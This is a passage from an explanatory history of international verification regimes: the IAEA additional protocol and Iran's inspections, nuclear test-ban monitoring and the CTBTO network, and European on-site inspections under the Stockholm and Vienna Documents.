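The Secretariat had wanted information on commercial, industrial and military activity near nuclear sites, and the United States had pressed for reports on dual-use equipment, which has both nuclear and ordinary uses, but neither proposal became a general duty. Brazil pointed out that one of its installations bought equipment from at least a hundred private companies, all of which might become subject to inspection. Developing countries feared that inspections would reduce the agency's budget for technical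 assistance. Germany, which had a large nuclear industry, resisted until President Clinton telephoned Chancellor Kohl, according to a paper by Oliver Meier that Rosenthal and colleagues quote.

The most persistent dispute was over which countries the protocol would bind. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010), in the second volume of the *Review*, write that the protocol could not have won consensus without commitments from the five nuclear-armed members of the NPT. Countries such as Germany and Japan did not want to take on new burdens while those five took on none. India and Pakistan, which were outside the treaty, wanted the protocol to apply only to countries with comprehensive agreements. The committee settled the dispute in the protocol's foreword. A country with a comprehensive agreement that concludes a protocol must accept every measure in it, the nuclear-armed members choose which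 measures to apply, and other countries may adopt those they are prepared to accept.

Brazil had also proposed that the protocol not take effect until 50 or 60 countries had concluded one. This would have kept early joiners from bearing the burden alone, but it would also have delayed the protocol by years. By mid-December 1999, the Board had approved 46 protocols, but only eight were in force, according to the IAEA Bulletin (1999).

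### What the protocol adds

A country with a protocol declares much more to the agency, including its mines, nuclear waste, every building on its nuclear sites, its fuel-cycle research, and its manufacture and export of specified equipment. Governments need only make "every reasonable effort" to find out about some private research, because several said that their constitutions limited what they could demand from companies and citizens.

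Inspectors also gain "complementary access", a right to visit places that routine inspections do not reach. If a country declares that an old building on a reactor site is a storeroom, an inspector already at the site can ask to see it with two hours' notice. Most other visits require 24 hours' notice. If satellite images suggest that a factory elsewhere is making centrifuge parts, the agency first asks the government to explain, and can then request access to resolve the question. Inspectors can look around and take environmental samples, while the host can use managed access to protect commercial secrets and other sensitive information. The protocol forbids the agency from checking the declarations "mechanistically or systematically", so these visits should be selective.

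Complementary access lets inspectors ask to see a place such as a storeroom as part of their routine work, whereas a special inspection amounts to an accusation before the Board. A determined government can still refuse inspectors, as North Korea did, but refusing a routine request raises suspicion earlier.

The protocol also lets the Board amend the lists of activities and equipment that countries must report, on the advice of a group of experts. Changes take effect four months later, and countries don't have to ratify them. The European Union had wanted each addition to require an amendment to the protocol. The Board's power covers only the lists, and anything that widens inspectors' access still needs each country's consent.

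Adopting a protocol is voluntary, since the NPT requires a comprehensive agreement but no protocol. In March 2009, the NPT members without a protocol in force included Algeria, Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Mexico, all of which had more than one nuclear facility. On 30 June 2025, according to the IAEA, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had protocols in force. Of these, 138 had comprehensive agreements, and the other six were the five nuclear-armed NPT members and India.

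The agency may reduce some routine inspections in a country that joins if it has drawn a "broader conclusion" that all the country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It can draw this conclusion if it finds no diversion of declared material and no sign of undeclared activity. The Arms Control Association lists Australia as the first country to receive this conclusion, in 1999, and counts 69 by June 2017.

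### Did the old agreements already cover undeclared activity?

By asking for new powers, the agency may have weakened its claim to powers it already had. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck observe that some Board decisions in the 1990s suggested the agency could apply protocol measures in countries that had not signed a protocol. In their view, the existence of the protocol implies that the agency cannot do so, "politically, if not also legally".

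Two lawyers have disagreed about whether INFCIRC/153 always covered undeclared material. Laura Rockwood, formerly the IAEA's chief safeguards lawyer, argues that it did, because its opening paragraphs refer to "all" nuclear material in peaceful activities and give the agency both a right and an obligation to ensure that safeguards apply to it. On her reading, the protocol gives the agency better tools to meet an obligation it already had.

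Daniel Joyner, a professor of international law, reads the agreement more narrowly. He argues that it lets the agency verify declared material, but that only a protocol gives it the authority to investigate whether a country has undeclared material. In Arms Control Law's *Additional Protocol Negotiating History* (2014), he argues that Rockwood relies on a history that contains little about what governments other than the United States thought. He cites the second volume of the *Review*, which records that many governments assumed the new measures needed new authority.

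That record supports Joyner on the specific measures but gives much less support to his wider claim. A government can believe that inspectors need new permission to visit a centrifuge workshop and still accept that they may ask whether a declaration is complete. In March 1995 the Board said that safeguards should verify the "correctness and completeness" of declarations, a principle it had already defended in North Korea, which had no protocol. Joyner's best reply is that the Board cannot rewrite an agreement on its own, as the Secretariat had warned. Still, the agreement's text uses the word "all", and Rockwood has the stronger argument about the agency's purpose. Without a protocol, though, the agency has few ways to pursue that purpose short of a special inspection.

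### Closing a loophole without a crisis

In the 1970s the agency began to offer a small quantities protocol to countries with little or no nuclear material. To qualify, a country had to keep no material in a nuclear facility and stay below set limits, such as one kilogram of plutonium or ten tonnes of natural uranium. For countries that qualified, the agency suspended most of the usual safeguards, including its right to inspect and the country's duty to provide an initial report. This saved both sides work, but it left the agency unable to check whether a country qualified. Iraq had used similarly small amounts of nuclear material, which were exempt from inspection, in its secret research.

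The Secretariat discussed the problem informally during Programme 93+2 and took it formally to the Board about a decade later. In May 2005 it proposed either to stop approving these protocols or to tighten the standard text. The Board chose to tighten the text that September. Mayhew's *Proactive or Reactive* treats this as a clear case of acting in advance, since no particular country had caused a scandal. The revised text restores the requirement for an initial report and the right to inspect, and it ends the exemption when a country decides to build a nuclear facility.

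The Board could change the standard text but not the protocols that countries already had, so each country had to accept the revision or give up its exemption. Nearly twenty years later, some had done neither. For 2024, the IAEA drew safeguards conclusions for 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards, but not for the other 15, which still had the original text.

In February 2004, after Abdul Qadeer Khan confessed on Pakistani television to running a secret trade in nuclear weapons technology, President George W. Bush called for a special committee on safeguards. The Board created it in June 2005 as Committee 25. The committee discussed satellite images, laboratories and whether to amend the protocol's equipment lists, but it disbanded in 2007 without agreeing on any recommendations. Mayhew blames the bitterness left by the invasion of Iraq, frustration over slow nuclear disarmament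 and a vague mandate. The small quantities reform had a defined fault and a draft text to fix it, and it required most countries to give up very little. Committee 25 had few of these advantages, and its members had no wish to use the clause that allowed the Board to amend the equipment lists.

### The state-level concept

The agency had also been changing how it planned inspections. Under its traditional approach, inspectors checked similar reactors in much the same way, whatever country they were in. Under the "state-level concept", analysts consider the country as a whole, work out the routes by which it could most plausibly acquire material for a weapon, and concentrate inspections on those routes. Inspectors might therefore check a fuel store more closely in a country with a reprocessing plant than in one without.

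The agency had worked partly in this way since the 1990s, and presented it as a working method that needed no new agreement. When it prepared to extend the approach to more countries, a group of members led by Russia objected in 2012. They feared that analysts would make subjective or political judgements and rely on intelligence from a few governments. Countries with identically worded agreements might then be treated differently. The General Conference asked for an explanation, and the director general sent the Board a report in 2013 and a much longer one in 2014.

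The objection had some force, since outsiders can check a mechanical rule more easily than an analyst's judgement, though supporters could reply that uniform inspections waste effort on countries where a particular route to a bomb does not exist. The Secretariat kept the method and gave assurances that it would create no new rights or obligations and would not change the interpretation of existing ones. By 2018, according to the Arms Control Association, the agency had state-level approaches for 130 countries with comprehensive agreements. Those countries held 97% of the safeguarded material in all countries with such agreements.

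In 1992, the Board reaffirmed a disputed power within months of the discoveries in Iraq. Two decades later, with no comparable shock, the Secretariat had to spend two years explaining a change in planning methods. By then, members had also seen that a change the Secretariat called technical could have large consequences.

### Iran's withdrawal from the protocol

Iran signed an additional protocol in December 2003, after the exposure of its enrichment programme, but never ratified it. It applied the measures voluntarily until February 2006, when the Board voted to report it to the Security Council. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran resumed them provisionally in January 2016, until its parliament could consider ratification. The United States left the deal in 2018. In December 2020 Iran's parliament passed a law ordering the government to stop applying the protocol unless sanctions were lifted,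 and the government stopped in February 2021.

Iran's provisional application of the Additional Protocol gave inspectors wider access for five years, but Iran could end it with a domestic law. A ratified protocol would have been harder to leave, because it lasts as long as the safeguards agreement does. After Iran stopped applying the protocol, inspectors could still visit declared plants under its comprehensive safeguards agreement, but they lost complementary access and the broader declarations that the protocol required.

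Iran also stopped applying modified Code 3.1. The agency maintains that a country cannot drop this rule on its own. Shortly before the war of June 2025, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Under modified Code 3.1, Iran should have sent design information when it decided to build the plant.

Even without the protocol, the Board kept asking about undeclared material and requested a full assessment, which the director general delivered in the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed nuclear sites later that month. After talks in Cairo, inspectors returned, and by November the IAEA (2025) reported inspections at many of the facilities the attacks had not damaged.

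This recovery did not last. In September 2026 Rafael Grossi, the director general, told the agency's General Conference that the United States and Israel had attacked Iran again that year and that inspectors had left, as reported in ABC Color's *Grossi insta a la comunidad internacional a reafirmar su compromiso* (2026). He said they had carried out no checks for more than six months, apart from one at the Bushehr power plant in June, which Dünya's *UAEA'dan İran uyarısı* also mentions. They visited Bushehr again in mid-September, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). But Bushehr runs on low-enriched fuel from Russia and is not the main concern.

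That concern is a stock of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%. At 60%, it would contain about 264 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the amount that the agency treats as enough for a possible weapon. The agency has lacked "continuity of knowledge" about the stock since June 2025, meaning that it can no longer tell from its records, seals and visits where all of it is. If inspectors return, they will have to find and measure the stock again before they can resume ordinary accounting. They have also never seen the Isfahan plant.

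Iran told the agency in November 2026 that inspections could not resume until the American military threat ended. Grossi has proposed "gradual, technical steps" towards resuming them. Iran's comprehensive agreement does not allow it to suspend inspections, but neither that agreement nor a ratified protocol could have kept inspectors safe at a site under attack.

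## Nuclear test monitoring: a network built before the ban took effect

Governments can monitor nuclear tests from abroad, whether or not the testing country agrees, because a large nuclear explosion shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away. Measuring a country's uranium, by contrast, requires inspectors to enter the country. Governments have built a worldwide network to monitor nuclear tests, although the treaty banning all such tests is still not in force. Small underground explosions have always been difficult to identify because the ground movement they cause can look like an earthquake on a seismometer.

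### Three inspections or seven

In July 1958, scientists from both Cold War blocs met in Geneva to work out how to monitor a complete test ban. They agreed that instruments could easily detect tests in the air or the sea. A test deep enough underground releases no radioactive debris, so only its seismic waves can be detected from a distance. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) describes a British proposal at the meeting for 160 to 170 monitoring posts. The posts would have identified about 90% of earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion (equal to 5,000 tons of TNT), and inspectors would have had to investigate the other 10%. The Soviets estimated that there would be 20 such cases a year, and the Americans estimated 100.

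The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing later that year and negotiated over inspections. According to TIME's *World test ban chronology*, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year in August 1960, in reply to an American suggestion of 20. It withdrew the offer in November 1961, a few months after it had resumed testing. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, accepted inspections again in December 1962, partly because of a misunderstanding. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a digest of American diplomatic records, describes an informal talk, without an interpreter, between the US negotiator Arthur Dean and a Soviet deputy foreign minister. The Soviet side apparently believed that Dean had offered two to four inspections, but Dean insisted he had said eight to ten. In February 1963 the United States lowered its request to seven, but the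 Soviet Union would go no higher than three.

The value of an inspection depended on how many tremors the seismometers left unexplained. Suppose Soviet territory had 20 such tremors in a year, one of them a secret test, and inspectors chose among them at random. They would have a 15% chance of visiting the right place with three inspections and a 35% chance with seven. With 100 unexplained tremors, the chances would fall to 3% and 7%. Better seismology could therefore be more useful than four extra inspections, by explaining more of the tremors and helping inspectors choose among the rest.

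Khrushchev thought more than three inspections would amount to spying. He was interested in automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", but President Kennedy replied that the United States would need many more than the two or three on offer. When talks opened in Moscow on 15 July 1963, Khrushchev refused all inspections. The negotiators turned to a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and initialled it ten days later. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that leaving out underground tests removed the need for the inspections that worried the Soviet government.

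This Partial Test Ban Treaty had no verification system of its own. It greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but the three countries could go on developing weapons through underground tests. The largest American underground test, in 1971, yielded nearly five megatons (million tons of TNT), and the largest Soviet one, in 1973, yielded four.

American scientists faced a technical problem in 1963 because they knew little about Soviet earthquakes. But *In Pursuit of a Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (Schmalberger, 1991) warns that arguments about verification can also hide a lack of political will. The military wanted to keep testing, and better seismometers would not have changed that. American officials began preparing for larger underground tests in August 1963, the month the three governments signed the treaty.

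### Project Vela and the seismic arrays

After a panel of scientists called for more research in 1959, President Eisenhower started Vela Uniform, a programme to improve the detection of underground tests. It continued through the 1960s, although no treaty limited such tests. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute that began with American funding, puts the programme's cost at about $450 million by 1970. Some AI researchers now propose using the programme as a model for testbeds for verification equipment.

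Vela paid for 125 standard seismic stations in more than 60 countries. They greatly helped the study of earthquakes, but single stations were not sensitive enough to detect and identify small explosions reliably. Seismologists therefore built arrays, which are groups of seismometers spread over a wide area. A wave from a distant explosion reaches each instrument at a slightly different time. A computer aligns the recordings and adds them, so the signal grows while much of the random background noise cancels out. In the ideal case, the ratio of signal to noise improves with the square root of the number of instruments, so 100 instruments improve it tenfold. The delays also show roughly where the wave came from.

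The US Defense Department built an array of 525 sensors in Montana, about 200 kilometres across. In 1968 Norway agreed to host another, because its geology was good for recording Soviet tests. The agreement allowed both countries to share the data openly. After the Cold War, researchers compared the Norwegian recordings with American and Soviet test records. According to PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, the array had recorded every test. Negotiators in 1963 couldn't have known such an array would work so well, but the result suggests that the technical case for leaving underground tests out of their treaty grew much weaker over the following decades.

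### Measuring yields under the 150-kiloton limit

By 1974 the Soviet Union was pressing for a complete ban. The United States resisted because it was concerned about verification and keeping its weapons reliable. The Arms Control Association's *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* recounts that Henry Kissinger and Andrei Gromyko, who ran the two countries' foreign policy, agreed in March to ban only explosions above a yield they had yet to choose. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, signed that July, set the limit at 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

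An explosion of that size is easy to detect. The two governments disagreed about how accurately they could measure it from abroad. Seismologists estimate yield from the magnitude of the tremor, with a formula of this kind:

magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

The value of a depends on the geology. The rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan carries seismic waves better than the rock under the American site in Nevada, so the same explosion gives a higher magnitude there. If b is 0.75 and analysts use a value of a from Nevada that is 0.3 too low for Kazakhstan, they will overestimate the yield by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5. A legal test of 150 kilotons would then appear to have a yield of more than 370 kilotons, which would be illegal.

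The Reagan administration rejected the treaty because of concerns about verification, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. *Test ban compliance*, an article in Science, describes the American alternative, a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into the ground close to the nuclear device. As the shock wave spreads, it crushes the cable, and instruments measure how fast the cable shortens, which indicates the yield. This method avoids the uncertainty about how seismic waves travel to distant stations, but it requires foreign technicians to work at the test site.

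In 1987 specialists from American and Soviet weapons laboratories met in Geneva to help the diplomats. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* describes their proposal for experiments in which each side could check the accuracy of the other's methods. In August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and in September American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan.

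The two governments then completed a new verification protocol in 1990. It gave each side the right to take its own measurements at the other's test site for tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, and allowed inspectors to examine the site for those above 35 kilotons. The treaty came into force on 11 December 1990, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits to the success of the joint experiment.

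That is probably only part of the explanation. Relations had improved after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, and by 1988 American statistical studies had found that earlier Soviet tests were consistent with the limit. Both governments now wanted an agreement, and the experiment gave them a way to settle the technical dispute. It also set a precedent for access to test sites, which the Soviet Union had refused in 1963.

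### The Group of Scientific Experts and its three trials

Monitoring a worldwide test ban would require data from many countries. In 1973 two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded that occasional meetings of experts were achieving too little. Their idea of a permanent group won support, and on 22 July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts. The group, which included Soviet and American experts, had to design a system for exchanging seismic data, while diplomats continued to handle the question of a ban. North and Stead write in *The GSETT-3 Experiment and the Prototype International Data Center* that the group had to agree unanimously on every report and procedure.

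The group divided the data into two levels. Level I consisted of brief measurements, such as the time and strength of a signal. Level II consisted of the recordings themselves, which contain far more information but were too large for routine exchange in the 1970s.

The first trial, GSETT-1, ran from 15 October to 15 December 1984 (North and Basham, 1985, *Canadian Contributions to the Group of Seismic Experts (GSE)*). The Center for Seismic Studies, which worked on the trial for the United States, describes it as a voluntary exchange. The participating countries sent mainly Level I data by telex over the World Meteorological Organization's network. The trial showed that countries could pool seismic measurements through an existing channel, though the data they exchanged left out most of what their instruments had recorded.

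Thirty-four countries supplied data from 60 stations for GSETT-2, which ran from 22 April to 9 June 1991. They exchanged full recordings as well as brief measurements, and centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington analysed them. The group's progress report, published by the Conference on Disarmament (1991), describes several problems. About half the stations were in or near Europe, and there were few in Africa and South America. Roughly 20% of the signal reports arrived late. Only about 40% of the events on the final list were reported by all four centres. North and Stead note that reconciling the four sets of results was so complex that the participants came to prefer a single centre.

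GSETT-3 began full operation on 1 January 1995 with one prototype data centre near Washington. The Conference on Disarmament's *Rapport du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques à la Conférence du désarmement* (1996) reports 60 participating countries. Stations now sent continuous recordings, and the centre later added data on underwater sound, low-frequency sound in the air and radioactivity. By February 2000 the centre had catalogued 99,212 events. It published a bulletin for every day except one week in May 1995, when its database failed. This record showed that a single centre could run the system day after day. A permanent centre in Vienna took over on 20 February 2000.

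The trials gave the negotiators of the 1996 treaty a design that was already running. But North and Stead say the move to continuous data happened because rapid political changes removed long-standing objections. Once governments wanted a monitoring system, the experts' work made one possible much sooner. It had also kept specialists from rival countries working together until then.

### How the network operates without the treaty

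The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature on 24 September 1996, bans every nuclear explosion, however small. Its verification system must be ready on the day the treaty enters into force, so work on it had to start before then. On 19 November 1996 the signatories set up a Preparatory Commission to build the system and run it provisionally. The commission is usually called the CTBTO, after the organisation it will become once the treaty is in force.

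Under this arrangement, the network does not depend on ratification. A country that has signed but not ratified the treaty can sit on the commission, host stations and receive data. The commission can also gain years of operating experience before the treaty takes effect.

The plan for the International Monitoring System lists 337 facilities in 89 countries: 321 stations and 16 laboratories. The stations include 170 that are seismic, 11 that detect sound in the oceans, 60 that detect infrasound (sound too low-pitched for people to hear) and 80 that collect radioactive particles from the air. Forty of those 80 are also meant to detect radioactive noble gases, such as xenon, which can leak from an underground test.

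If a country explodes a device underground, the seismic stations record the waves within minutes. The data centre in Vienna uses the arrival times to calculate the event's location and size, and filters out clearly natural events. Weather models then show where any escaping gas would drift. Seismic data alone cannot be used to distinguish a nuclear blast from a chemical one of the same size, but the right mixture of xenon isotopes at a station downwind is strong evidence that the explosion was nuclear. The centre sends its data and analysis to governments, which are responsible for verification.

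According to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), 293 stations and 14 laboratories were certified as meeting its technical standards at the end of 2025. Another station, at the American Palmer base in Antarctica, was certified on 5 October 2026, bringing the total to at least 308 of the 337 facilities, or about 91%. Alaska Native News' *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system* reports that the Antarctic station completed the American part of the network, although the US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999. China, which also has not ratified the treaty, had a station certified in 2025.

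These governments have good reason to take part because they receive data on other countries' tests, and hosting stations doesn't give anyone access to their weapons laboratories or test sites.

The commission's budget for 2026 is about $139.3 million, the same as in 2025. The CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) puts total budgets since 1997 at about $3.1 billion, of which around 80% went to verification. By the end of 2025, however, the commission had collected only about 84% of that year's contributions in dollars, down from 95% a year earlier. Some of its equipment is now past its planned life.

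The network has detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea declared from 2006 to 2017, according to the CTBTO's *International Monitoring System Map*. In *Less testing was a choice. So is the future*, Floyd (2026) says the network can detect an explosion equal to 500 tons of TNT, about 3% of the Hiroshima yield. Robert Floyd heads the CTBTO and has an interest in its reputation, but the North Korean record supports the claim that the network works. The record is weaker evidence that the network can detect secret tests with smaller yields, because North Korea announced all six of its tests.

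### What has to wait for ratification

On-site inspection is the most important power that the commission lacks. If seismic data pointed to a suspicious event, inspectors could search the area for radioactive gas, aftershocks or a collapsed cavity. At least 30 members of the treaty's 51-member Executive Council would have to approve the search, but the council will not exist until the treaty enters into force. The European Leadership Network's *The CTBT a success story and keystone for reinforcing the NPT regime* adds that governments also cannot make full use of the treaty's consultation and clarification procedures until then.

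For now, inspectors can only practise. The commission held large field exercises in Kazakhstan in 2008, Jordan in 2014 and Namibia in November 2026. Africanews' *Experts gather in Namibia for nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) reports that the Namibia exercise brought together 250 experts. One team played the inspectors and another the inspected country. Such exercises can improve equipment and procedures, but they cannot show whether a government would let inspectors in after a real explosion.

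The treaty enters into force 180 days after the last of 44 named countries ratifies it. These are the countries that took part in the 1996 negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors, according to IAEA lists. The rule ensures that no country with nuclear weapons, or a good chance of building them, stays outside the treaty while others give up testing, but Carlson (2019) calls the rule "exceptionally difficult". Countries that have ratified meet regularly to press the others to do so, but they cannot waive the requirement.

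By September 2026, 179 countries had ratified the treaty, including 35 of the 44. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the other nine. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023.

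Russia said it wanted the same status as the United States, according to Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*. It stayed in the commission, and in December 2023, soon after the withdrawal, it finished the last of its 32 monitoring facilities. In a November 2026 interview with Chernenko, *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*, Floyd confirmed that Russia still sends data to Vienna and that Russian experts had joined the exercise in Namibia. So the withdrawal did little damage to the existing network, but it made inspections even less likely.

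### The testing disputes of 2025 and 2026

In January 2026 the CTBTO marked the longest period without a nuclear test since 1945. A few months earlier, President Trump had accused Russia and China of testing in secret and said he had told the Defense Department to start testing "on an equal basis". Both countries deny the accusation. AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026) reports that the State Department had been raising concerns about their activities since 2019. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, replied that his country would resume testing only if the United States did first.

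The network can help refute a claim that a country has carried out a large test. It is much less useful if the alleged explosion had a yield of a few tons, far below the level that Floyd says it can detect. An inspection might settle such a dispute if inspectors knew where to look, but China, Russia and the United States have withheld ratifications that are needed before one can take place. In April 2026 Floyd suggested that the three countries should ratify together, but six more would still have to ratify before the treaty could take effect.

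## Confidence-building measures that became inspections: Europe, and Argentina and Brazil

By the 1970s the two Cold War alliances could watch each other's armies by satellite, but a picture of massed tanks didn't show whether the crews were practising or about to attack. The Soviet Union and its allies had held manoeuvres in and around Czechoslovakia in the months before they invaded it in 1968. European governments began by asking one another to announce large exercises in advance, and within eleven years they had agreed to let foreign officers inspect those exercises at 36 hours' notice. Argentina and Brazil went from a presidential declaration to a joint nuclear inspectorate in about six years.

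### From Helsinki to Vienna

| Document | Troops that require notice | Notice period | Status | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki Final Act, 1975 | More than 25,000 | 21 days | Voluntary | None, though hosts may invite observers |
| Stockholm Document, 1986 | 13,000 | 42 days | Politically binding | Up to three a year in each country, with no right of refusal |
| Vienna Document, 1990 | 13,000 | 42 days | Politically binding | As in Stockholm, plus visits to check yearly data on forces |
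| Vienna Documents, 1992 to 2011 | 9,000 | 42 days | Politically binding | As in 1990, with more detailed rules |

Thirty-five governments signed the Helsinki Final Act, which concluded the first Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE). Under the Act's *Document on confidence-building measures and certain aspects of security and disarmament*, the signatories were to notify one another of major manoeuvres voluntarily. The Soviet Union, whose territory extended beyond Europe, was expected to report only those within 250 kilometres of its frontiers with other European participants. No government had the right to check a notice, so if one announced 26,000 troops and sent 40,000, only another country's intelligence service could contradict it.

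The next step came out of a CSCE follow-up meeting that opened in Madrid in 1980. *From crisis to strategy* (Graef, 2025) describes how the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and martial law in Poland almost wrecked the meeting. Neutral countries drafted a compromise that linked military talks, which Western European governments wanted, to stronger commitments on human rights. In 1983 the meeting agreed to hold a conference in Stockholm, whose mandate required new measures to cover the whole of Europe, bind governments politically and have "adequate forms of verification". The Soviet government thus accepted verification in principle before the specific measures had been decided.

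### Inspections that a host could not refuse

The Stockholm conference opened in January 1984 and spent its first eighteen months arguing about its purpose. The Soviet Union and its allies preferred general declarations, while NATO wanted concrete measures. Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985, and his summit with President Reagan that November helped move the talks forward. In the late summer of 1986 the Soviet delegation indicated it would accept on-site inspection, and the conference finished within weeks. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved*, this was the first time the Soviet Union had let foreign powers automatically inspect conventional forces deep inside its territory. In 1963 Khrushchev had rejected inspections of suspected nuclear tests as a form of spying.

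The CSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference* (1986) sets out the procedure. Suppose West Germany suspected that 20,000 Soviet troops were exercising near Minsk without prior notice.

1. West Germany sends the Soviet government a request that gives its reasons and the coordinates of the area. Every other participating state receives a copy.
2. The Soviet government has 24 hours to reply, and the reply must be yes unless the yearly quota is used up. It can dispute the reasons, but this does not delay the inspection.
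3. Within 36 hours of the request, up to four inspectors may enter the country.
4. They have 48 hours in the area, on the ground, in the air or both, with their own maps, cameras and binoculars.
5. West Germany sends its report to all the participating states.

The host could keep inspectors away from sensitive points and out of military installations, ships, vehicles and aircraft. But it could not close off land where a notifiable exercise might take place, except for small military installations. Inspectors could therefore count troops and tanks in the field without getting inside the equipment, which made it easier to balance transparency against security.

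No country had to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same country. A country's allies could therefore use up its quota with three friendly inspections. The negotiators noticed this and attached a statement that governments would not use their alliances to get round the system.

Stockholm was the turning point because it took the decision to inspect away from the host. Under Helsinki, a suspicious government could only ask for an explanation or hope for an invitation, whereas Stockholm let it send its own officers without first proving its case to a committee. The document was only politically binding, so a host could still break its promise and close the border. But it would have to do so within a day and a half, in front of 34 other governments, and the refusal would be a warning. *Accord at Stockholm*, an article from the time in the Bulletin of the Atomic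 Scientists, concluded that the agreement reduced a remote but significant risk of surprise attack.

The document also contained a few limits on military activity. A government could not hold an exercise of more than 40,000 troops unless it had announced it by 15 November of the previous year, or a year before that if the exercise involved more than 75,000. Observers gained the right to attend exercises, generally those with at least 17,000 troops. But a government had to announce surprise exercises, which commanders call without warning their own troops, only when they began, and had to invite observers only if they lasted more than 72 hours.

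The American-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles, signed in December 1987, also provided for on-site inspections (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, 2026). The Stockholm agreement may have made that easier by showing that Soviet officers could receive foreign inspectors without serious trouble. But both agreements followed the same change of policy in Moscow, so the sequence alone does not show that one led to the other.

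### What the Vienna Documents added

The CSCE states adopted the first Vienna Document in 1990. OSCE's *A new start for the Vienna Document* (2010) lists the measures it added. Each government would report the structure of its forces and its major weapons every year, and others could visit units to check the report. A country had to accept one of these "evaluation visits" a year for every 60 units it had, so a country with 240 units had to accept four. The document also provided for regular military contacts, a communications system, a yearly meeting to assess compliance, and a procedure for governments to demand an explanation of unusual military activity.

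The 1992 version brought in the states of the former Soviet Union and lowered the thresholds to 9,000 troops for notice and 13,000 for observers. The 1994 and 1999 versions added criteria for notice and a chapter on regional measures. The CSCE meanwhile became a permanent body, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE).

After the Dayton peace agreement ended the war in Bosnia in 1995, negotiators also used the document, together with a treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe, as a blueprint for arms control among the former enemies. OSCE's *Counting weapons, building peace* reports more than 830 inspections under that arrangement. These countries had fought one another very recently, so inspections evidently don't require a long period of good relations first. However, the countries did have foreign troops present and strong outside pressure to cooperate.

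### Revision by consensus

Governments could revise the Vienna Document quickly because it was not a treaty. Any participating state could propose a change in the Forum for Security Co-operation, the OSCE body for military matters. If all the states agreed, the new wording replaced the old on the day it was adopted, and no parliament had to ratify it. Governments updated the document this way three times between 1990 and 1999.

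They then failed to update it for more than a decade, even as armies shrank. The thresholds dated from a time when a division was the smallest force that planners worried about. By 2010, most exercises were too small to report, and the OSCE pointed out that troop movements before the 2008 war between Russia and Georgia had not been large enough to require observers. Governments also tended to use up the quota of three inspections early in the year, which left none for a crisis in the autumn.

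In OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011*, the participating states agreed to reissue the document at least every five years to try to prevent another long gap. Unlike the timetable in the chemical weapons treaty, this deadline changed nothing unless every government consented, so any one of them could make the states miss it.

About eighteen proposals were pending at the end of 2011, including lower thresholds, more inspections and multinational inspection teams. By Graef's count, governments have since proposed over 100 amendments and adopted four, all minor. One of the four, from 2012, asks a country with no exercise above the threshold to announce one smaller exercise a year. This does little to fix the main defect, which is that the threshold applies to a single activity under a single command. If an alliance splits a 24,000-strong exercise into three activities of 8,000 in three countries, none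 of them reaches the threshold of 9,000. According to Graef, exercises often stay below the threshold this way, sometimes deliberately.

### Why the updates stopped

The Vienna Document was due for its first scheduled reissue in 2016, two years after Russia annexed Crimea, but the participating states did not reach consensus. The Security and Human Rights Monitor reported that Russia linked modernisation to the overall state of European security. NATO had suspended practical military cooperation with Russia, and the Russian government saw little reason to let the alliance observe its forces more closely during the suspension. In 2019 Germany and 33 other countries, including every NATO member, submitted a full package of amendments. The German Federal Foreign Office's *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2025) says Russia rejected the package outright and blames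 Russia alone for the deadlock.

Germany is a party to this dispute, but the record since 2016 mostly supports its account. The eleven years of inaction before 2011 had wider causes, including a quarrel over the treaty on conventional forces, and some governments have always disliked measures that might restrict their own armies. Not every Russian specialist opposed change. Shakirov (2019), in *The Future of the Vienna Document*, a paper from Russia's PIR Center, suggested starting with technical matters, such as rules for inspectors' GPS devices and the use of drones to observe exercises. These changes would have improved inspections with little political difficulty, but they would have left the thresholds unchanged.

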